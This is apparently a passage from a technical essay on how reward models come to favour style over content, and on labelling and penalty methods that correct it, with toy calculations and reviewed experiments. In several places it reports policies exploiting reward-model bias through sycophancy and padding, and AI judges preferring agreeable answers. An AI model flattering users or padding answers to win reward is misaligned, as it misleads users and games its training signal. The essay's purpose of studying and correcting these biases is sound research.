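The squared penalty's steeper slope removes a large bias faster. If elaborate answers had won 99 of the 100 toy comparisons, the style weight would start at 4.60. Adding ten ties would lower it to 2.85, while adding ten pairs with the squared penalty instead would lower it to 2.54.

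But the squared penalty's steeper slope gives more influence to faulty rewrites. Suppose a rewrite drops a "not" and the reward model correctly scores the two versions 5 points apart. The squared penalty then pulls the scores together 2.5 times as hard as a tie label would. The slope for a strict preference between two ordinary responses never exceeds 1, so a few faulty rewrites can outweigh many correct human judgments.

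With the Bradley–Terry loss, the right α also depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer switches from it to Davidson's loss with ν = 1, every score doubles, which makes the penalty four times as large but the main loss only twice as large. When a model learns from ratings, α doesn't need to change with the rating scale, because multiplying every rating by 10 makes both terms of the loss 100 times as large.

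For the same reason, a developer can't simply copy Wu and colleagues' α of 10 into a model that learns from comparisons. In the toy model, 100 pairs at that setting reduce the style weight to 0.01, and a faulty pair with a margin of 5 would pull with a strength of 100.

A penalty whose slope levels off as the score difference grows avoids much of this trouble. One candidate is log cosh(m/2), which is the balanced tie loss minus log 2. Using it is identical to training with tie labels, and the developer can still choose the weight without claiming anything about what people prefer.

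### Constraints on whole distributions of scores

All of these penalties need a second version of the response with the same content. *Beyond Reward Hacking* argues that such versions are hard to produce because a response of length 100 has no obvious counterpart of length 50. Its ideal is counterfactual invariance, where a response's score would stay the same if only its length, or another chosen feature, were different. Comparing the scores of a style-only pair tests this directly. Without such pairs, the method relies on a weaker condition, that scores should be statistically independent of length across the whole dataset.

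The method imposes this condition by sorting responses into bins by length and comparing the distribution of scores in every pair of bins. It measures the gap between each pair with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that captures differences in mean, spread and shape. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the sum of these gaps.

Making a reward model's scores statistically independent of length doesn't guarantee that they are invariant to it. The model could add a point to longer answers on history questions and subtract one on coding questions, and the two biases could cancel out overall.

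The condition can also penalise a good reward model. Suppose elaborate answers have better content, worth half a point on average. A model that ignores style then gives elaborate answers higher scores, and the penalty counts the difference as bias. The model can remove the difference by giving style a weight of −0.5, but it would then score an elaborate answer lower than a plain one with the same content. A penalty on style-only pairs doesn't have this effect, because both responses in each pair have the same content.

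A conditional version of the method partly addresses this by comparing winners only with winners and losers only with losers. Long answers can then score higher overall if they win more often.

To test both versions, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained policies against the resulting reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

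The conditional penalty isn't always better. In another experiment, the models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 74% without a penalty, 58% with the conditional penalty and 88% with the unconditional one. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the conditional penalty gave higher accuracy in nearly every case.

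Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise correlations instead of comparing bins. With m now the winner's score minus the loser's, their loss for a pair is

−log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ ρⱼ²

Here ρⱼ is the correlation, within a training batch, between the scores and style feature j. Unlike the squared penalty, it doesn't change when all the scores double. K measures how similar the two responses are in style and equals 1 when they match exactly. It acts as a required lead for the winner, and the lead is largest when style can't explain the win. But λ₁ never exceeded 0.1, so the required lead raises the push on a pair with equal scores from 0.50 to at most 0.52, and any benefit more likely comes from the correlation term.

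The trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in different styles. Yet the model ranked 90.6% of pairs correctly when the better answer had the more elaborate style and only 46.9% when the worse answer did. Style evidently still determined how the model ranked many pairs, so a low correlation across the whole dataset doesn't rule out style bias in individual comparisons.

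The methods also differ in what the developer must know about style:

| Method | What the developer must supply | Style features it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty on pairs | A rewrite of each response | Any that differ within the pairs |
| Matching score distributions across bins | A measured feature for each response, to sort it into a bin | The measured feature |
| Correlation penalty | A numerical score for each feature of each response | The measured features |

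Length is easy to measure, but tone requires a judge. Ye and colleagues counted characters for length and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy from 0 to 10. They also had it rate creativity and helpfulness, which most developers would count as quality. Penalising a correlation between reward and helpfulness would defeat the purpose of the reward model, so developers need to choose features as carefully as they choose a label.

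### Using rewrites to reweight human comparisons

Style-only rewrites can also help without adding a term to the loss. In *DynaCF*, a program rewrites the winner of each human comparison in a plainer style, and the training code checks how much the winner's lead over the loser changes. The code gives less weight to comparisons where the lead changes a lot, because they probably teach the model more about style than about content. The weight is 1 minus the average change in the lead, reduced further if a rewritten winner falls behind the loser, with a minimum of 0.1.

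In the toy model, rewriting an elaborate winner in plain style lowers its score by w, so its comparison gets a weight of 1 − w. Comparisons with plain winners keep their full weight. The pushes in the two directions balance when

70(1 − w) σ(−w) = 30 σ(w)

which gives a style weight of about 0.38, slightly lower than with 100 balanced ties. This method can't bring the style weight to zero either, because the weights return to 1 as the bias disappears and the elaborate answers still have more wins.

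The code must keep recomputing the weights during training. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on RM-Bench pairs in which style favours the worse answer was 41.3% with the ordinary loss, 50.0% with continually updated weights, and 38.5% with weights computed once before training. Before training, the reward model hasn't learned which styles to favour, so changes in its scores can't show which comparisons will teach it the bias.

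## Whether two styles of the same content are equally good

Tie labels and consistency penalties push a reward model toward equal scores for two responses that differ only in style, while a plainer-preferred label pushes it to score the plainer response higher. To choose between these approaches, a developer needs to know which style people prefer when the content is the same. The developer must also decide whether that preference should count, because they may not want a policy that uses whatever formatting wins votes.

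### Reports and instructions

In an ordinary comparison, the label records which response a person picked after reading both. With synthetic pairs that differ only in style, usually no one has compared the responses, so the label instead specifies how the reward model should score them.

Suppose 80 of 100 readers would pick the padded basil list over the plain sentence. A tie label would be an inaccurate report of their choice, and a label preferring the plain sentence would be even less accurate. Either label could still be a sound training instruction. A developer who wants formatting to have no effect on reward would choose the tie, and a developer whose assistant reads answers aloud would choose the plain sentence, since a listener can't see bullets. If 80 readers would pick the plain sentence instead, a label preferring it would be a roughly accurate report, but the wrong instruction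 for a developer who wants the policy to use either style freely.

| Choice | Accurate as a report if | Right as an instruction if |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Readers are indifferent or split evenly | Style should earn no reward |
| Plainer-preferred label | Nearly all readers pick the plainer response | The policy should write plainly, even where readers like decoration |
| Consistency penalty | (It reports nothing) | Style should earn no reward |

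Whichever of these labels the style-only pairs get, only the ordinary comparisons can reflect a preference for elaborate answers, so training on both kinds of data produces a compromise. In the toy model with 100 ties, elaborate answers have a 60% chance of winning, between the 70% in the comparisons and the 50% implied by the ties.

When Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on pairs that were identical except for one formatting pattern, they counted a win rate near 50% as unbiased. They didn't ask people to vote on those pairs, so the 50% is also a standard they set rather than a measured preference. They argue that training can amplify even a real preference for formatting well beyond what readers wanted, so their case for the standard doesn't require readers to be indifferent.

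The operators of Chatbot Arena have separated the two meanings by publishing two rankings of models, one fitted to the raw votes and one that estimates and removes the effect of length and formatting on those votes. The adjusted ranking helps compare models on substance, but it isn't direct evidence about style-only pairs, because the votes compare answers with different content. A longer answer may have won because it contained more information.

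### What depends on the invariance assumption

Moya and colleagues assume that style alone doesn't change people's preferences. Votes can refute this invariance assumption if it is meant to describe what people prefer, but not if it is a design decision to treat styles as equally good.

The proof that ties shrink the style weight depends only on the statistics of the feature differences, so ties would still shrink it if everyone loved lists. Concluding that the smaller weight is better requires the invariance assumption, which sets the correct style weight to zero. If people who use the finished assistant also like lists, a reward model with a smaller style weight will predict their choices less accurately.

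The assumption also requires separating style cleanly from content, which is hard even in a made-up example. To illustrate a tie, Moya and colleagues pair a short hotel description with one that adds a "detailed amenities list", and treat the two as equally useful. But the list adds content, so someone who needs a pool or parking would find the longer description more useful.

### How people vote when only the style changes

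The most direct evidence comes from the human votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues compared with their reward models. Each feature had 100 pairs, and each pair received three votes. The votes came from outside judges, fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for rating AI output. The judges could pick either version, or "Tie" if they saw no difference, and had to explain their choice.

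The table omits vagueness because outside judges rated only the other four features. The unanimous counts are calculated from the agreement rates in the paper. The last column gives the share of majority decisions that favoured the exaggerated version.

| Exaggerated feature | Pairs with a majority for one version | Unanimous | Exaggerated version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and structure | 95 of 100 | 40 | about 90% |
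| Jargon | 91 of 100 | 29 | 20.9% |
| Length | 89 of 100 | 14 | 33.7% |
| Agreeing with the user | 85 of 100 | 19 | about 50% |

A tie label would misrepresent judges' preferences on most of these features. Judges clearly preferred structure and disliked jargon, and few pairs were tied. The wording partly explains why ties were rare, since two answers can differ visibly and still be equally good, but it doesn't explain the lopsided votes on structure and jargon.

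Labelling the plainer version as preferred would reflect the judges' preferences reasonably well for jargon but would be badly wrong for lists. For length, it would overstate a mild preference that majority voting made look strong. The majority favoured the shorter version in two thirds of the 89 decided pairs, but the three judges disagreed in 75 of the 89. If every dissenting vote went to the other version rather than to "Tie", between 39% and 50% of the individual votes favoured the longer answer.

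Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on these pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, who leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which leaned towards them. But people had strong preferences in opposite directions on individual features, favouring structure and disliking jargon. A developer who applied one label to all five features because the human average is close to zero would be wrong about both structure and jargon.

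When only style differed, lists won about 90% of comparisons and jargon won 20.9%. In the reward models' training data, where content also varied, lists won 65.5% and jargon won 54.4%. A list could lose there because its facts were worse, and jargon could win because it came with a more expert answer. The researchers also suggest that judges notice a feature more when little else differs. Under either explanation, a style's win rate in ordinary comparisons doesn't reliably show whether judges prefer that style, and for jargon it suggests the opposite of their preference.

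These votes have limits. The questions about structure, jargon and length were single sentences in English, and people may want less structure in a long conversation. The paper's appendix also gives the same instruction for making the plain versions of the structure pairs as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers did use that instruction, the result for lists is much harder to interpret.

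A label can record a preference accurately and still be a bad training target. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning responses were systematically longer, and responses that won more often tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. A reward model trained on those preferences would learn to favor length where a patient needs accuracy.

### Prompts that call for a particular style

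Style is no longer just a matter of taste when the user asks for a particular one. If the prompt says "answer in one sentence", the padded basil list is wrong, and if it asks for a table, a paragraph with the same facts is wrong. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish features that depend only on the response, such as length, from those that also depend on the prompt, such as following instructions. A request for brevity makes length part of following instructions, so the two versions no longer differ only in style and should get a strict preference.

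Many prompts imply a style without naming one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of prompts for which a short answer is ideal and counts everything beyond a minimal sufficient answer as excess. On such prompts, a label that prefers the plainer response is both an accurate description of the pair and a suitable training target. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a summary should be more concise than creative writing.

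Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build this dependence into the reward model. Their model calculates a quality score and a length score for each response, and a further component reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

score = quality + p(prompt) × length score

They trained it on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions, and compared it with two methods that suppress length on every prompt. They call a pair length-sensitive if length legitimately matters to the user and length-neutral otherwise. The table shows how often each model misranked these pairs.

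| Reward model | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Errors, length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length suppressed by rebalancing the data | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Length suppressed by a separate length score | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Suppressing length everywhere reduced errors on pairs where the shorter answer won but added errors where the longer one won. Some of this follows from the test itself, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of winner and loser, not by reading the prompts. On pairs sorted this way, a model that stops favouring long answers will almost automatically show this pattern. The results show that a uniform correction makes some judgments worse, but not how many prompts really call for a long answer.

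To see what a reward model learns when every prompt gets the same style label, suppose 50 of the toy model's 100 comparisons come from prompts that ask the assistant to compare several products, where a table helps. Elaborate answers win 45 of these and 25 of the other 50, so the total is still 70 wins. A reward model with a single style weight would learn 0.85 for both kinds of prompt. A model that can adjust the weight to the prompt would learn log(45/5) = 2.20 for product comparisons and zero elsewhere, and these weights accurately reflect the preferences in the data. The developer then adds 50 style-only pairs for each kind of prompt, all with the same label.

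| Label on every added pair | Style weight, product comparisons | Style weight, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.20 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.85 | 0 |
| Squared penalty, α = 1/8 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Plainer-preferred | −0.20 | −1.10 |

Here, labeling the pair a tie and applying the penalty both have no effect on prompts where style didn't matter, and they remove more than half of a useful preference on prompts where it did. Labeling the plainer response as preferred trains the model to score responses with tables lower, even when the user needs a table.

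The obvious remedy is to exclude prompts that call for a style from the pool. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model record whether each question in their training data explicitly or implicitly asked for a list, and a developer can use the same check as a filter. The excluded prompts can still be useful. A developer can make two copies of a response pair, add a request for brevity to the prompt in one and a request for a table to the prompt in the other, and give the copies opposite winners. The reward model can't fit both labels with a fixed bonus for either style, so it has to use the prompt.

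### Readers who disagree

One reader's taste can vary with the task. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants, includes a profile of a user who wants short paragraphs by default, tables for comparisons and bullets only when rushed. Another reader may want bullets everywhere. If half of all readers always prefer lists and half always prefer prose, a tie is accurate for the group as a whole but wrong for every reader in it.

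A reward model that gives each response a single score can only learn an average of such tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a policy trained on this average may serve some groups badly. They also describe a harder problem that arises when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. For example, medical experts ask specialised questions and tend to like the jargon-filled answers they receive. The data then can't show whether the jargon suits the question or the reader, and a model may use it when a worried patient asks something similar.

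They demonstrate this with an existing dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Some simulated users judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness, and the researchers control how often the user's goal matches the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, three reward model designs all scored just under 55% on pairs where they didn't match, barely better than guessing, even though each model received the user's goal as an input. Accuracy on the mismatched pairs rose as the goal and prompt type matched less often in training.

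Style-only pairs should likewise be assigned to judges at random, so that experts and beginners both see the jargon-heavy version of the same answer. Each person should also judge enough pairs to show whether they have a consistent preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed at most three judgments per person in each study, so their split votes on length could come from readers with firm but opposite preferences or from readers who barely cared, a difference that matters for a tie-aware loss.

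### When the rewrite has changed the content

All of this assumes that the two versions have the same content. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer "but change *nothing* else", yet in one of their examples the longer version adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day. A reader may prefer that version for the added fact rather than its length.

Small quality differences unrelated to style do little harm, as the simulation with near-ties showed, but differences that consistently favour one style can bias the reward model. Suppose the plainer version in every added pair lacks something worth half a point, and the reward model has learned from other data to score this content correctly. If the style weight is w, the elaborate response leads by w + 0.5. A tie label pushes this lead towards zero, so the style weight moves towards −0.5. The reward model learns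 to give plain responses a bonus that cancels out the half point lost for the missing content.

Fitting the toy model to such pairs gives these style weights:

| Pairs added | Tie, exact rewrites | Tie, lossy rewrites | Squared penalty (α = 1/8), lossy rewrites | Plainer-preferred, exact rewrites | Plainer-preferred, lossy rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.62 | −0.88 |
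| 300 | 0.20 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −1.55 | −1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −2.69 | −3.15 |

Unlike ties between exact rewrites, ties between lossy rewrites can give elaborateness a negative weight in the toy model. The weight stays above −0.5, so the fuller answer always scores slightly higher than its shortened version. The squared penalty gives almost the same result at this α. Labeling the plainer answer as preferred reverses the ranking. With 100 pairs, the shortened answer scores 0.38 points higher than the fuller one, and the gap keeps growing with more pairs.

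If the longer rewrite instead introduces a false detail that makes it half a point worse, the plain version should be labelled as preferred. Labelling such pairs as ties moves the style weight towards +0.5, and 1,000 of them leave it at 0.53 instead of 0.07, so the policy still gets over half a point of reward for padding. The developer would see equal scores on similar held-out pairs and might conclude that the bias had gone.

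The guarantee that ties act only on style doesn't apply when the two responses also differ in content. Moya and colleagues discuss RRM, an existing method that takes two responses written for *other* prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. RRM requires no rewriting and no list of suspicious styles, and the label seems fair when neither response answers the question. But the two responses generally differ in content, so the tie also changes the weights on content. Moya and colleagues leave the effect of such ties as an open question.

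To find rewrites that lost content, a developer can ask judges whether either version contains something the other lacks before asking which they prefer. If a language model does the checking, the developer should test it both on pairs where the longer answer mostly adds filler and on pairs where the shorter one has lost content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests five AI judges this way. Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer in the filler pairs and picked the complete answer in 96% of the others. The study treats either a tie or a weak preference for the shorter answer as a sensible verdict on filler, so it doesn't settle which of those two labels to use.

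### Equality as far as the judge can see

A judge who labels two responses as equally good may have missed a difference in quality. Advocates of ties accept this limit, but a judge who takes more care than the original annotators can still remove part of the error. Suppose a reader's impression of an answer has a correlation of 0.8 with its real quality after a glance and 0.95 after careful reading. If a hasty reader makes all of the careful reader's errors plus some independent ones, careful reading removes about four fifths of the variance of the hasty reader's errors. Ties approved by careful readers can reduce the reward for whatever causes the errors that careful reading removes, but they can't correct the errors that careful readers still make.

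The limit is less severe for rewrites than for ties between independently written answers, because the judge only needs to check that both versions make the same claims. The judge doesn't need to know which claims are true, as it would to approve a tie between two different answers about a drug. If both versions of a rewritten answer cite the same invented study, they are equally bad, so a tie is still the correct label.

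But this only works if the judge can recognise a claim. Replacing "this may help" with "this helps" looks like a change of tone, so a hurried judge would label the pair a tie, but the confident version is false if the evidence is weak. Language models may be poor at catching a related fault. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more agreeable version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Changes in confidence or agreement therefore need a stricter check than changes in bullets or bold text.

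## What the experiments show about ranking accuracy

A label that stops a reward model from rewarding style could also make it worse at telling good responses from bad ones. The usual test of that ability is RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) count equally towards the average score, and random guessing scores 50%.

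Two studies from Google DeepMind trained on tie labels and reported RewardBench accuracy. A third study, on length, made pairs with the same content but didn't label them.

### Ties between off-topic answers

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the earlier DeepMind method, treats pairs of answers written for other prompts as ties, with a target probability of one half. It also adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt is labeled better than an answer written for a different prompt.

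Each original comparison yields 14 new pairs, eight with a winner and six ties. The researchers started from about 700,000 comparisons, so they had far more new pairs than they needed, and most were too easy to be useful. They first trained an ordinary model, then ran it on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, as a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and predicts which is better instead of scoring each one separately. Its RewardBench average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Hard chat improved by 14 points and safety by 5, while chat fell from 97.8% to 96.5% and reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that style matters less in maths and coding, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points.

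These results don't show how much the ties contributed, because the model also trained on the new pairs with winners. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained a version without ties, but they tested only the policies trained with it and didn't measure its ranking accuracy.

### CROME

For their method, CROME, Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to make new pairs. For each prompt, Gemini listed five qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrote the preferred response to be worse on one quality, or the rejected response to be better on one. Each rewrite was meant to leave everything else unchanged. These rewrites were added to the training data as strict preferences.

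The researchers created ties by taking two answers to the same question and placing them under an unrelated prompt. In one example, two summaries of the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about standards for serial cables. The training loss is the sum of the ordinary loss and the balanced tie loss, which has a weight of 1.

CROME filters its new pairs the same way RRM does. It keeps a tie only if an ordinary reward model gives one response more than a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a margin above 0.85. This is a rough version of choosing ties by margin. Filtering cut the data from 21 times the size of the original set to about 3.5 times.

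The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs. The last three rows are for ordinary reward models, which score each response separately.

| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, original data | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise, CROME | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
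| Separate scores, original data | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Separate scores, CROME | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

CROME beats RRM by 5.3 points for pairwise models but by only 2.0 for models that score responses separately. With the latter, RRM is better on hard chat. Most of CROME's lead comes from safety and reasoning, where content matters more than formatting.

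CROME lowered chat accuracy slightly compared with training on the original data alone, by 0.4 points in the pairwise model and 1.0 in the other. Srivastava and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and chat accuracy fell in all four cases, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Each loss is small enough to be noise, but a loss in all six cases suggests a real effect. As in the emoji task, accuracy also fell on data like the training set, here by about half a point on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons.

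CROME doesn't always lower chat accuracy. When the researchers started from 20,000 comparisons in Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, CROME raised chat accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0% and the overall average from 85.4% to 90.4%.

More data alone doesn't explain CROME's gains. Giving RRM 50% more examples left its average at about 82.5%, while CROME still reached 86.0% with a third fewer.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, CROME scored 63.6%, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on the original data and 62.0% for RRM. But CROME was the least accurate of the three on maths and on following precise instructions.

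CROME also did better on reWordBench, Wu and colleagues' altered version of RewardBench. The pairwise model's accuracy was 60.0% with the original data, 64.7% with RRM and 72.7% with CROME. Nearly three quarters of the lead over RRM came from four of the 23 alterations. Three put jailbreak text before a safety prompt, and the fourth swapped the answer formats in maths problems. CROME led RRM by 5.6 points on paraphrased pairs. The reWordBench average therefore only loosely measures how well a model ignores length and formatting.

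### Which ties helped

CROME changes two things at once, since it adds strict preferences about content as well as ties. To separate them, Srivastava and colleagues trained pairwise models with the same content pairs and different kinds of ties:

- **Unrelated prompt:** two answers moved under a question that neither addresses, as in the main method.
- **Paraphrase:** an answer and a reworded version of it.
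- **Content-aligned:** the preferred answer and a rewrite of the rejected one, which takes on the content of the preferred answer but keeps its own style.

The table gives each model's accuracy relative to RRM, in percentage points.

| Ties added to the content pairs | RewardBench | Hard chat only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated prompt | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
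| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Half unrelated prompt, half content-aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Only the half-and-half mixture beat having no ties on both benchmarks, which contradicts the paper's claim that every kind of tie did better than none. On RewardBench, paraphrase and content-aligned ties did very slightly worse than no ties, by margins that could easily be noise. On reWordBench, unrelated-prompt ties did about a point worse.

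Most of CROME's improvement came from the content pairs. Without ties, the model scored 3.5 points higher than RRM on RewardBench. Adding unrelated-prompt ties raised the score by another 1.9 points, with nearly all of the gain in the hard chat category. Accuracy in the other three categories changed by at most 0.3 points.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that unrelated-prompt ties succeed because they avoid the problems of rewriting. A paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and its style changes may not resemble those found in real use. Content-aligned rewrites match the preferred answer only approximately, and changing the content also changes some of the style, so the tie no longer covers those style features. Placing existing answers under an unrelated prompt requires no rewriting and makes every difference between them irrelevant.

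This explanation fits the RewardBench results but not those on reWordBench, where unrelated-prompt ties came last. The difference may lie in what a model learns from each kind of tie. If a model has learned to reward bullet points, the authors write, training on unrelated-prompt ties teaches it to reward them only when the answer is relevant. The model could score both responses in every such tie equally and still give a relevant answer 0.85 points for being a list. Content-aligned ties act directly on relevant answers, and reWordBench tests relevant answers too.

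Paraphrases and content-aligned rewrites are the only style-only pairs in this comparison. Labelling paraphrases as ties barely changed accuracy (−0.2 points on RewardBench and +0.7 on reWordBench). Labelling content-aligned rewrites as ties raised reWordBench accuracy by 3.3 points. These pairs contrast the styles of two independently written answers, which probably differ more than the styles of an answer and its paraphrase, and according to the theory of ties, a stronger contrast should remove more bias.

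Reasoning accuracy was 2.5 points lower with content-aligned ties than with no ties. This may be because it's hard to turn a wrong solution into a right one while keeping its style. If the rewriter fails, the tie trains the model to score a correct solution and an incorrect one equally.

### Same content, no label

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, also generated responses with the same content but different lengths. They used these to find comparisons where length had determined which response was preferred, and never trained on a response paired with its own rewrite. They excluded ties from training, so their style-only pairs got neither a tie label nor a plainer-preferred label, and they used no consistency penalty.

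The method starts from comparisons in which the preferred response, A, is longer than the rejected one, B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to the length of B while keeping its content. If a reward model scores A above B but the shortened A below B, length probably determined its original ranking. When more than half of such tests on a pair reverse the ranking, the researchers add B and the shortened A to the training data, with B labelled as preferred.

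This label is risky. The shortened A and B are about equally long, so the pair provides no direct information about length. The label implies that B has better content, although people had chosen A and nobody had compared B with the shortened version. If A won partly because it was more accurate, the new label is wrong. The tests also depend on the reward model that makes the choices, which flagged 47% of the pairs. The paper identifies this model only as OpenLLaMA-3B, the name of a general-purpose language model.

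About half of the 412,000 training pairs have this form. In the rest, the preferred response is paired with a version of similar length whose content has been altered, for example by calling a musician's fourth album the fifth.

The researchers checked the rewrites with a classifier they had trained to tell the two kinds apart. It accepted more than 99% of the same-content rewrites, but its training labels recorded which kind each rewrite was meant to be, so one that accidentally dropped a fact could easily pass.

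They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter reward model that already strongly favored long answers. The first row of the table covers Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people preferred the much shorter response.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter response preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
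| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |

Fine-tuning sharply reduced length bias, but every result afterward, including chat accuracy, is within three points of 50%. On these tests, the model ranks responses about as well as random guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning didn't harm general performance, but the only reason average accuracy didn't fall is that the original model was no better than chance overall. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added weights, kept chat accuracy at 73.2% but didn't reduce the bias, leaving accuracy on the first test at 24.8%.

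### When a benchmark punishes a correct change

The original model's scores also show how a bias can raise a benchmark score. The model ranked 72% of chat pairs correctly but only 33% of safety pairs. A likely reason is that better chat answers tend to be longer, while the better response to a harmful request is often a short refusal. A preference for length would therefore raise the chat score and lower the safety score.

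Liu, Xiong and colleagues give the extreme case, where a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens if the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs. A model that ignores length and judges content correctly 75% of the time would score lower, but training a policy against it would be much safer.

To see how this affects a comparison of labels in the toy model, suppose every test pair has one elaborate and one plain answer, and the reward model also scores content. The better answer's lead in content score is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1. With a style weight of zero, the model ranks 84.1% of pairs correctly. A positive weight raises accuracy on pairs where the better answer is elaborate and lowers it on pairs where the better answer is plain. The last three columns give accuracy when the better answer is elaborate in 30%, 50% or 80% of pairs.

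| Style-only pairs added in training | Style weight | 30% elaborate | 50% elaborate | 80% elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 68.2% | 76.4% | 88.6% |
| 100 balanced ties | 0.41 | 78.2% | 82.2% | 88.1% |
| 40 plainer-preferred | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 100 plainer-preferred | −0.62 | 85.8% | 79.8% | 70.8% |

On the 80% benchmark, the uncorrected model scores highest, and completely removing the bias lowers the score by 4.5 points. On the 30% benchmark, the order reverses and the overcorrected model scores highest. The unbiased model scores highest only on the balanced benchmark. A developer who chose a label by its average score on an unbalanced benchmark would mostly be measuring the benchmark's mix of long and short winners.

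CROME's small chat losses could come from this effect, if better chat answers in RewardBench are usually longer. On the 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter, CROME raised the pairwise model's accuracy from 65.3% to 83.1%, compared with 68.6% for RRM.

A test made only of pairs where the better response is shorter can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always picked the shorter response would get every pair right. The Chatbot Arena test that Kim and colleagues used has the same problem. It is fairer to report accuracy separately for pairs where the better response is longer, shorter or about the same length.

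### The comparison that is missing

None of these three studies shows which label to give a style-only pair, because none compares different labels on the same pairs. CROME's experiments vary the kind of pair but label every one a tie. RRM also labels its neutral pairs only as ties, and Kim and colleagues leave same-content pairs out of training. Comparing results across the papers doesn't help much either, because the base models, data and rewriting methods all differ.

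In one CROME experiment, Srivastava and colleagues based the rewrites on surface features (emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice) instead of the five content qualities. Accuracy on RewardBench fell well below that of the standard method. But the change also removed the useful content pairs, so the drop can't be attributed to how the model learned to treat style.

Two experiments from earlier sections come closer, because each treated the same pairs in more than one way. But both treatments in Wu and colleagues' experiment push the two responses' scores together. The experiment on translation and summarisation used pairs that differed in content, and it trained policies directly, without a reward model.

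A direct test would use one base model, one set of human comparisons and one pool of style-only pairs that people had voted on. The researchers would train one reward model without the pool and others that differ only in how they treat it:

- a balanced tie label
- a plainer-preferred label
- a plainer-preferred label with the margin capped at zero
- a soft target equal to the share of people who chose the plainer response
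- a squared consistency penalty

Giving each treatment the same number of pairs would be misleading. At the toy model's starting style weight of 0.85, a plainer-preferred pair lowers the weight 3.5 times as strongly as a balanced tie, so it might look better or worse only because it corrects more. The researchers should try several pool sizes and compare models that end up with the same average margin on held-out style-only pairs. In the toy model, two labels that produce the same style weight produce the same reward model. If real models with equal margins still differed in accuracy, the label would be having another effect, such as teaching a preference for hesitant wording introduced by a rewriting tool.

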